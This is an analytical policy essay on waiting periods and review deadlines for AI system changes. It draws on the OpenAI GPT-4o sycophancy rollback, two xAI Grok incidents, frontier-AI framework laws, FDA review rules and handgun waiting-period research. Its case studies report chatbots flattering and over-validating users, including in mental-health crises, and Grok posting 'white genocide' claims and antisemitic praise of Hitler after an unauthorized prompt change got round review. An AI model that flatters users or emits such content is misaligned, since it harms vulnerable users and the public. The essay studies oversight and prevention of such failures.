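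The experts were uneasy, but accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers only said the model "felt" slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had a warning before the launch. It went ahead because users in the A/B test liked the new version, which they were also more likely to come back to every day. In May the company called this the wrong decision.

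More days of the same testing would probably have changed nothing. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and users like flattery, so another week would have produced stronger evidence for launching. In the simple model of waiting, the daily discovery rate *k* was close to zero for these tests, and *r*, the chance that a discovery changes the decision, was low because the people who did notice something were overruled.

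Extra time might have helped if OpenAI had used it differently. Work on a test for sycophancy was already under way, and a finished test would have given the experts a score to weigh against the A/B results. But a ten-day wait could easily have ended before the test was ready. A better rule for this case would let an expert's objection delay the launch until somebody has investigated it and answered in writing, however long that takes.

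Users found the flaw within about two days of the full release, but releasing early and watching for problems would still have exposed many people to it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so an A/B test on only one percent of them would have reached five million people. OpenAI judged the testers' reactions by aggregate measures such as ratings and usage, which did not capture what users complained about in words a few days later.

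The remedies OpenAI promised mostly fit this diagnosis. Problems of behavior, such as deception or a bad personality, could block a launch even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgment. The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests, planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would comment on some models before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates. None of these measures sets a minimum waiting period. If OpenAI follows them, they raise *r* and *k*, which would have helped more in April than a longer wait.

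The rollback also had a weakness, because it restored a version from late March that Altman counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. An earlier version would have lacked the late March version's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn version was in general use for only a few days, so a waiting period for that update alone would probably have prevented little of this harm.

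### Two failures at xAI

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users' posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt for these replies so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that the person responsible had got around its review process for prompts. It did not name the person or give a time when the fault ended. The company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out, so its controls had failed twice in about three months.

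xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that feeds into Grok. The update accidentally brought back outdated instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic conspiracy theories and praise of Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* cites xAI as saying that the update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), xAI says it first noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. If both statements are right, Grok kept posting for at least three hours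 after the company noticed.

xAI then ran experiments to find the lines responsible. They told Grok to reply like a human and "keep it engaging", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company removed the old code and published the new prompt.

In May, the obvious missing safeguard was a second person's approval. Whoever changed the prompt had ignored the rule about review and would presumably have ignored a rule about waiting too. If xAI's software had required a second employee to approve any prompt before activating it, it would have stopped a lone employee without adding a delay. A waiting period could still have helped, because the second person may be junior to the first, or tired at 3 a.m., and a delay until the following afternoon gives other colleagues a chance to object. It would also make publication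 more useful. xAI promised that the public could review its prompt changes, but it didn't promise to publish them before they took effect. If the May prompt had appeared on GitHub a day in advance, someone outside the company would very likely have noticed the change.

A second approver could easily have passed the July update to Grok, because the harmful instructions came in by accident through other code. An approver with a week to reread the code might have passed it too. To find the problem, somebody had to run the updated Grok on real posts and read its replies. Since xAI noticed the problem within hours of the update, a trial run of a few hours would probably have revealed it.

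### Fast tightening and slow loosening

If a ten-day wait had applied to every change, OpenAI could not have started its rollback until May 8, and xAI would have had to keep the outdated instructions until July 18. xAI could still have switched Grok off if the rule didn't count that as a change.

A sensible rule would let a company roll back a change, add a safeguard or switch off a feature immediately, but make it wait before loosening a safeguard or giving the system new powers. People continue to be harmed while a needed safeguard is delayed, but a delay in loosening one usually just means that users do without something for a little longer.

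Commercial pressure also tends to favor loosening. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and linked to a memo calling for 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Some users had complained that GPT-5, the safer model, was cold. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and the company said that adults could soon have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, and it seems that allowing it could have waited for their answer.

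The case for treating the two directions differently can be written as an inequality. Suppose that a proposed change is good with probability *q* and otherwise bad. Delaying a good change costs *h* per day, and a bad change does harm worth *g* per day. Without a wait, a bad change stays in use for *D* days before somebody reverses it. With a wait of *T* days, reviewers always find out which kind of change it is. Waiting is then better if

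(1 − q)·g·D > q·h·T

An urgent rollback should go ahead at once because its *q* and *h* are both high. A loosening usually has a lower *h*, and often a lower *q* as well.

When nobody knows whether a change will help or harm, the value of waiting depends heavily on how long a mistake would last. Suppose *h* equals *g* and the wait is ten days. If the company would reverse a bad change after three days, roughly as OpenAI did in April, waiting is worthwhile only if *q* is below 23 percent. If a bad change would stay in use for 120 days, that threshold rises to 92 percent. Slow harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, therefore seem to make a stronger case for waiting than sudden ones. But this holds only if reviewers can find in ten days what might take months to show up among users, which is doubtful for emotional dependence.

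### Changes whose direction is unclear

Many changes, like Fable 5's new classifier in 2026, make one thing better and another worse.

| Change | What improves | What may get worse | Should it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's April update | Memory, fresher data, use of feedback | Restraint on flattery | Yes |
| Rollback to the March version | Less flattery than in April | Any real gains made in April | No |
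| Fable 5's new classifier | Protection against a known attack | Ordinary coding work | No, but it needs a prompt review |
| Searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of self-harm | Help for people in danger | Privacy | Yes, unless there is an emergency |
| GPT-5's less validating personality | Less support for delusions | Comfort for users attached to the old model | Yes, but briefly |

The April update is the hardest of these changes for a rule based on direction, because the engineers thought they were improving the model and nobody would have labeled the update a loosening. Nor can a reviewer tell a change's direction from its form. OpenAI used a late-night edit to the system prompt as an emergency remedy in April, and the same kind of edit caused xAI's trouble in May.

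The fast route therefore has to be narrow. A company could reserve it for returning to a version that has already passed review, and for blocking something or switching it off. Staff can check fairly quickly whether a change fits one of those descriptions. Every other change would wait, including supposed improvements. If an update adds one filter and removes another, the company should split it so that the new filter can go in at once and the old one stays until the wait ends.

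A waiting period for removing safeguards can also discourage engineers from adding them quickly. An engineer who knows that a new filter will take ten days to remove may hesitate to add it at 2 a.m. on thin evidence. Filters will also accumulate, and some will hinder the people who defend computer networks. A partial solution is to let the company remove an emergency safeguard quickly, with a second person's approval, until the safeguard has had a full review. After that, the waiting period would apply. Someone who dislikes the safeguard could remove it in the few days before the review, but users would be no worse protected than under the last reviewed version.

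### Changes to a developer's own safety rules

A company can also loosen its rules for deciding what is safe enough to release. Large AI developers publish these rules in documents that recent laws call frontier AI frameworks. These cover, among other things, which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what safeguards they require. If a company raises the level of danger at which a safeguard becomes mandatory, every later release becomes easier to approve, and people testing the models may never notice that the rules changed.

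*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. After a material change to the framework, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The 30 days are a deadline for giving notice, so a company could loosen a threshold on March 1, release a model under it on March 2 and publish the new framework on March 31.

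The law limits this somewhat. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Readers might be able to tell from the report that the standard has changed. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. But the developer can publish the report at the moment of release, which gives no one a chance to object beforehand.

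The developer must also describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The required assessments concern catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They probably would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's messages about South Africa.

New York and Illinois have also adopted the 30-day rule. The governor of New York signed its version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) on July 6, 2026. Most of that act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins only in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,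 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of early December 2026, only California's rule is in force. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. An auditor may discover that a company broke its own rules, but perhaps many months later, and the audit covers compliance with the act, not whether a looser rule is wise.

Congress has considered the same approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a summer 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, that would also require publication within 30 days. The draft would let the director of CAISI order an extra audit after a substantial modification to a model, so this check would also come after the change. In July, two House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which includes risk-management frameworks and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set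 national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4, Congress had before it three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, but this would amount to a waiting period only if the law also set a minimum time.

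The purpose of the California law helps explain why it allows late notice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Learning about a change 30 days late is nearly as good for this purpose as learning about it in advance, but much worse for someone who wants to stop a bad change.

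Legislators could turn the notice into a waiting period with a small amendment. A company would have to publish a looser rule 30 days before it took effect, but could apply a stricter one immediately. The delay should be a small burden, because developers don't need to rewrite their frameworks every week, and the laws require a review only once a year. Some changes, such as replacing a numerical threshold with expert judgment, would again be hard to classify, and those should wait. A more serious weakness is that a company can avoid amending its framework by interpreting the existing text more generously.

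### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to AI medical software in advance, which avoids a separate wait for each one. A company normally needs the agency's authorization to sell such software, and must submit a new application to change it significantly. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. A company that follows its plan can make the changes listed there without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

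In the plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the first part describes the intended changes, such as retraining the program on images from new scanners. The second part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the program, testing it and installing the update, with pass marks that the company sets in advance. For example, the new version might have to detect at least 95 percent of the strokes in a set of scans it has never seen, with no more false alarms than before. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks. The company can install an update the day it passes, but the plan doesn't allow it to release one that fails. The plan also can't be used to add tumor detection, because that would go beyond the program's intended use.

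The FDA thus reviews a procedure before anyone has built the update. This saves time and makes it harder for people who want to launch to decide afterward that a failed test doesn't matter. The law also guards against gradual drift. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing device. A competitor taking this route must compare its device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, without changes made later under a plan.

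A plan catches only the faults that somebody thought to test for. The April update to GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's test questions and in its A/B test, so it would have qualified for automatic release under a plan built on those tests, and the experts' unease would have had even less influence. Stroke software also differs from a chatbot's personality in that it does one task and doctors can check its answers.

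Such plans would suit narrower parts of an AI system better. For instance, Anthropic and a regulator could agree that the company may retrain Fable 5's classifier whenever the new version catches at least as many attacks as the old one and flags no more harmless requests. The classifier Anthropic installed before Fable 5's return would have failed the second condition, so someone would have had to decide whether the added protection justified the trouble it caused programmers.

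## Legal deadlines for regulators' reviews

When a company has to wait for a regulator's decision, the law also has to settle what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. It can treat the proposal as approved, treat it as rejected, or give the regulator more time. Lawmakers are now making this choice for AI. American drug and merger regulators have worked under different versions of it for decades.

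### Clinical trials and mergers

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial. It must then wait 30 days, after which the trial may begin if the FDA hasn't objected and an ethics board has agreed. The 30 days are both a waiting period for the company and a review deadline for the agency, with deemed approval if the agency doesn't object.

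If the FDA raises no objection during the waiting period, the trial can start when the period ends. The agency can also let the company start earlier. To extend the wait, it imposes a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or because the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. A reviewer can impose the hold by telephone and explain it in writing later. Once the company has answered the agency's concerns, the FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days, but the trial cannot start until it does, even if the reply is late.

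Deemed approval is easier to accept here because the first trials of a drug usually involve a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, so a mistake harms few people. Selling a new drug could expose millions of people to a mistake, and it always requires the FDA's explicit approval.

Large mergers follow a similar timetable under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders. The agencies can end the wait early if the companies ask, although the agencies suspended this practice for about four years from February 2021. Either agency can extend the wait by making a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then can't complete the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and gathering the material often takes months.

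A company that is slow to hand over documents therefore only delays itself. Some companies choose a longer wait by withdrawing their notice and filing it again, which gives the agency another 30 days and may persuade it not to make a second request.

When the waiting period ends, the companies may merge, but the agencies haven't approved the merger and can still sue to undo it years later. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator act against a model after its release, though that would achieve little once the weights were public.

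In both regimes, a small staff can let most proposals through and concentrate on a few. In most years, the agencies make second requests in only about 2 or 3 percent of reported deals. This works if reviewers can recognize the worrying cases within 30 days. A merger reviewer can use market shares as a rough first guide, but no comparable number exists for a frontier model. Its reviewer may have to do much of the testing to learn whether more is necessary.

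### Drug approvals just before the deadline

The FDA has deadlines for deciding whether a company may sell a drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that help the agency hire reviewers. In return, the agency aims to decide most applications within a set time, at first 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market. But Congress has to renew the program every five years, so a record of missed deadlines would embarrass the agency and possibly cost it money.

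*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after the act took effect, FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. It then compared drugs that the agency had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it had approved at any other time, counting the safety problems that emerged once patients were using them.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
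|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. This estimate is very imprecise because the FDA and drug makers rarely withdraw a drug. The true odds ratio could be above 20 or close to 1, which would mean little difference between the groups.

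FDA staff objected in a letter to the same journal. They argued that the study's data on individual drugs contained errors, and that the link with safety problems was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. With so few withdrawals, moving two or three drugs from one group to the other can change the result. Carpenter and his coauthors reran the analysis with corrected data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which used richer data and again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines leave less time for the last stage of deliberation.

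Part of the pattern could be due to some drugs being harder to judge, rather than to rushed reviews. The FDA can approve an easy drug early, while a doubtful one is likely to use up all the available time. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably at least as hard to judge. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established. On this evidence, I think it probably made some decisions worse, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

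Deadlines also get good drugs to patients sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access under the act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Some of that gain came from the extra reviewers the fees paid for, rather than from the deadlines.

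A reviewer who still has doubts two days before the deadline can approve, refuse or be late. Lateness shows up in the agency's statistics right away, whereas a bad approval may take years to be discovered and a refusal needs reasons that the reviewer may not have yet. On day 28 of a 30-day review, a CAISI reviewer would face the same pressure to approve, even if nothing happened automatically on day 30. An agency could reduce this pressure by letting reviewers record "not enough time" as a result, and by publishing how many of its reviews end in the last few days.

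### What happens when time runs out for AI

The main AI rules and proposals handle the end of the period in very different ways.

| Rule or proposal | Length | Who may object | What expiry means | Who may extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 60 (2024 text) | 30 days | National authority | The test counts as approved, unless national law rules this out | No provision |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Left to Congress | CAISI may criticize but not block | The developer may release without penalty | Nobody |
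| Anthropic's framework | No fixed period | A government agency, on listed grounds | An emergency restriction ends | A court |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 45 days, then 90 | Secretary of Commerce | The restriction ends | The Secretary, after a fresh finding |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | New federal regulator | No release without approval | Not applicable |

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act covers tests of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before the systems go on sale. The developer submits a plan to a national authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority hasn't answered within 30 days. In member states whose law doesn't recognize tacit approval, the developer has to wait for explicit approval, even if that takes longer than 30 days.

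The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the act would have opened Article 60 to AI in more kinds of products, but it did not change the 30-day clause. As with drug trials, other protections limit the harm from approval by default. People generally have to consent to take part, the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and a test may last no more than six months, with one extension of up to six more. These rules do not cover the general release of a model such as GPT-5.6.

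OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the blueprint's text and comments on each provision.

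CAISI could never refuse permission under this plan, so the effect of a missed deadline would be that the public lost the findings the developer would otherwise have had to publish. A developer that expected bad findings would therefore benefit from a delay, and could help cause one by answering technical questions slowly. A remedy, based on the merger rules, would be to start the clock only when the developer has handed over everything the testers need.

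Anthropic's own framework, published the same month, has no fixed review period (Anthropic, 2026). Large developers would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly and give it access to their most capable models. The evaluator would review the developer's risk report, due at least every six months, so its verdict on a new model could easily come after the release. Under one enforcement option, if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly, a government agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem.

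This is close to letting a reviewer record "not enough time" as a result, and it avoids setting a fixed number of days, which might suit one model and not the next. But a developer can't know in advance how much time is enough, and an agency may learn only after the release that it had too little. Anthropic also offers ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to sue to impose any remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

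People who wanted strict rules criticized Anthropic's later proposal to Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill leaked in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

### Restrictions that expire

The FRONTIER Act limits how long a government ban can last but sets no deadline for a review. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July 2026 version, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary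 renewed it with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The export controls imposed on Fable 5 on June 12 had no end date. A provisional order issued that day would have expired on July 27 unless the Secretary had reached a final finding by then. The controls lasted 18 days, so the limit wouldn't have brought the model back sooner, but Anthropic's customers would have known the latest date by which the government had to justify the restriction. The July version would also have made provisional orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could presumably still have given a different reason, such as export policy.

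An expiring ban protects developers from a government that forgets about them or wants to punish them, but it also lets a dangerous model back onto the market if an overworked department doesn't finish its paperwork in time. Requiring a new finding every 90 days is a reasonable check when the facts are changing, for instance because the developer is repairing the model, but if the danger is permanent, officials have to prove the same thing four times a year.

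This act would set no minimum period for examining a model before its release. The largest developers would retain an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, for continuing assessments. If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would also have 72 hours to report a safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier House draft. These short deadlines would get information to officials quickly, but once a model has been released, the information may come from harm that has already happened.

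The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains one true waiting period, which applies to the regulator. The bill lets an official raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the rules cover. Raising them frees some developers from their duties, and the change can't take effect until at least 180 days after publication. A developer, by contrast, could loosen its own safety framework and explain why up to 30 days later.

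### Approval before release

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give the government access to a model 45 days before its public release. Executive Order 14409 allows for at most 30 days, and that period ends when trusted partners get access. Under the bill, access alone would not stop a release.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further. He introduced it on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call its approval requirement a full licensing regime and compare it to the Trump administration's current practice. They mention no time limit for the decision. If the final law set no limit, a regulator's failure to respond would block a developer just as a refusal would, and the developer could wait indefinitely without a formal refusal to challenge in court.

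The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from the same week, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models before internal as well as external use, which neither the executive order nor OpenAI's blueprint requires. They could start before a model is finished, so the same testing might require a shorter wait afterward. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

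Senate negotiators had been discussing a federal power to block AI models since at least September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

### The dispute over deemed approval

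Developers have good reason to want an agency's silence to count as approval. An agency can hold up a product for months without issuing a ruling that the company could appeal. The delay may come from a staff shortage, which isn't the company's fault, or from officials who dislike the company. Anthropic's legal fight with the administration in 2026 makes the second possibility a realistic concern. Khan grants that OpenAI's design keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its users, and considers this aim legitimate.

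She objects that such a rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". CAISI is most likely to miss its deadline when several companies release powerful models at once, which is also when competition gives each company the strongest reason to hurry. A developer could even deliberately submit a model just after two rivals had submitted theirs.

An invented example shows how much the default matters. Suppose CAISI has four teams, and each needs 20 days to evaluate a model. If four models arrive on the same day, the teams finish every evaluation by day 20 and the default doesn't matter. If ten arrive, the teams finish four by day 20, four more by day 40 and the last two by day 60. In the table, a developer releases its model as soon as its evaluation is finished or the rule allows it.

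| What happens after 30 days | Models released without a finished evaluation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | 6 of 10 | 26 days |
| One extension of 15 days, then the developer may release | 2 of 10 | 33 days |
| No release until the evaluation is finished | 0 of 10 | 36 days |

In a temporary rush like this one, the extension allows four more evaluations, with an average delay of seven days. Khan similarly suggests either replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension or ensuring that funding keeps up with the number of evaluations.

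An extension helps much less when the shortage is permanent. If ten models arrived every month, the four teams could finish only six, and at least four in ten would go out unevaluated whatever deadlines the law set. If the regulator's silence counted as a refusal, the queue would grow by four models a month. After a year, 48 models would be waiting, and the next developer to join the queue would wait about eight months. Developers fear this outcome, and they are right that no agency should be able to impose it by neglect.

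Reviewers may also come to treat the extended date as the real deadline. The bunching of drug approvals suggests that many evaluations would then end around day 44 instead of day 29. To prevent this, Congress could allow an extension only if CAISI had begun testing on time and named a specific question it still needed to answer. The clinical hold works roughly like that but has no end date.

The default could also depend on how easily the company can undo the release. If the deadline passed without an answer, the company could begin a staged release of a model that stays on its servers while the testers finished. It would have to wait for an answer before releasing a model with public weights. This would put the strictest rule on open-source developers, who often have the least money to get through a delay, so a maximum period and a right to go to court would matter more to them than to OpenAI.

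The default when an agency misses a deadline also affects who lobbies for its budget. Before 1992, drug companies couldn't sell a new drug until the FDA answered, and they accepted fees because they wanted faster answers. If they could have sold drugs without an answer, they would have had less reason to pay for more reviewers. Similarly, an AI company that may release its model whenever CAISI is overloaded has little reason to want a larger CAISI.

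### CAISI's capacity

Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2024. The House draft of June 2026 would provide $100 million a year, mainly for CAISI to set standards and oversee private auditors, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The draft would not let CAISI block releases. CAISI's position is also insecure because it rests on a Commerce Secretary's decision, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains. The draft would give it a basis in law.

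Khan doubts that computing power would be the main constraint at $100 million a year, because testing a finished model costs much less than training one. The larger costs are experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and secure facilities for tests that use classified information. Special hiring rules would let CAISI recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap. CAISI would also have to rely on people who had recently worked for the companies they were testing.

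Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so she questions why OpenAI's plan relies on a new industry of certified private assessors when government testers might be ready sooner and would be easier to keep independent. But five developers can produce many more than five models a year, and each model may come in several versions. OpenAI's blueprint does not specify how different a new version must be before it needs another evaluation, and that threshold would affect CAISI's workload as much as its budget does.

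New duties would compete with the testing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties the act would give its new office in the Commerce Department. The office would have to write its main regulations within 180 days, set up confidential channels for incident reports, read the reports, license the verification organizations and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. It could charge fees to cover some of its costs, as the FDA does. But the FDA had been reviewing drugs for decades when Congress gave it deadlines, while this office would have to hire its first staff after the 180 days had begun.

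## Handgun and abortion waiting periods

American laws on handguns and abortion make people wait before acting on their own decisions, whereas the FDA's deadlines limit how long a reviewer may take over somebody else's proposal. States have adopted and repealed these waiting periods at different times, so researchers can compare outcomes across whole populations with and without an enforced delay. Both kinds of law are also bitterly disputed, on grounds that measuring the effects of a delay could not settle.

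### Handgun laws from 1970 to 2014

A handgun waiting period is a required delay between buying a gun and receiving it. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, lists 13 states and the District of Columbia as having waiting periods for at least some guns. Most last between 3 and 10 days, but Hawaii's lasts 14 and Minnesota's 30.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, gathered every change to these laws between 1970 and 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states. Suppose, to invent some figures, that gun homicides fell by 20 percent in the adopting states and by 5 percent elsewhere. Something that affected the whole country presumably caused the 5 percent, so only the other 15 points would count toward the law. Economists call this a difference-in-differences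 design. The equation is

ln(r_st) = α_s + λ_t + β·W_st + γ·B_st + δ·X_st + ε_st

Here *r* is the rate of gun homicide or gun suicide in state *s* and year *t*. α stands for permanent differences between states, and λ for whatever affected all states in a given year. *W* is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 if it doesn't, and *B* is the same for background checks. *X* stands for poverty, income, alcohol consumption and similar factors, and ε for everything left over. β is the effect of the waiting period. Luca and colleagues found that gun homicides fell by about 17 percent, which corresponds to a β of roughly −0.19. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent, depending on which other factors were in the equation.

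These figures measure the law's effect only if, without the law, the adopting states would have followed the same trend as the other states. That is a strong assumption, because states choose their own laws and may adopt a waiting period alongside other measures against crime.

The second design partly avoids this problem because it uses waiting periods whose timing the states did not choose. From February 1994 until November 1998, the federal Brady Act required a five-day wait for handguns from licensed dealers so that local police could check the buyer's background. An instant computer check then replaced the wait. Many states already had a wait or an instant check, so the act created new waiting periods in only 19 states. Using data from 1990 to 1998, Luca and colleagues again found 17 percent fewer gun homicides, along with 6 percent fewer gun suicides.

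The two identical homicide figures rest partly on the same evidence, because the longer study includes the Brady years and the Brady Act accounts for many of the law changes it covers. The homicide result holds up when the equation lets each state follow its own long-term trend, but the suicide result does not. Non-gun homicides did not change significantly, which suggests that killers did not switch to other weapons. Some versions of the analysis suggest that a few suicidal people did switch to other methods.

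### Later handgun studies

In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018), Edwards, Nesson and colleagues counted both explicit waits and the delays that permit requirements cause. They found 2 to 5 percent fewer gun suicides but no significant change in homicides. In a conference draft, they also looked separately at killings by spouses and partners, where sudden anger should matter most, and found no effect there either. Their data begin in 1990, so they don't cover the laws of the 1970s and 1980s. That might explain part of the disagreement with Luca and colleagues, but Luca's team found its homicide effect in the 1990s too.

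RAND, a research organization, has reviewed this literature several times, and in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) it rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate". In January, RAND (2026) published its final scheduled review, which covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. In the announcement, RAND reported greater confidence in laws that require a permit to buy a gun but didn't mention waiting periods. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, the review still lists waiting periods among the policies associated with fewer suicides and some reduction in homicides.

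Another analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, compares six kinds of gun law, and its estimates for waiting periods are much less certain. The central estimates are 2 percent fewer gun suicides and 1 percent fewer gun homicides from the fifth year after adoption, but both uncertainty ranges include an increase. The estimate for all gun deaths is 5 percent fewer. Suicides and homicides make up nearly all gun deaths, so the total could hardly fall by a larger percentage than both of them, and the mismatch shows how imprecise the estimates are.

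Arnold and Priestley (2025) also studied the Brady Act and found about 5 percent fewer gun suicides and 2 percent fewer suicides of all kinds. According to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, the effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait. People who lived closer to such a state could drive there and buy a gun the same day.

*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) covers the longest period of any study, using county records from 1959 to 2019. Gun suicides fell by 12 percent after states adopted a waiting period and rose by 4.5 percent after other states repealed one. Several details suggest that the 12 percent figure is too high. After a repeal, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6 percent, nearly three times as much as gun suicides. A gun law should have little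 effect on suicides by other methods, so something else was probably pushing up suicides in the same states. The paper also reports a fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people but only 0.92 in the whole population. Those figures are very hard to reconcile, because most Americans are white. What seems to be an earlier draft (Compta and Hadah, 2025) put the overall fall at 0.5, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

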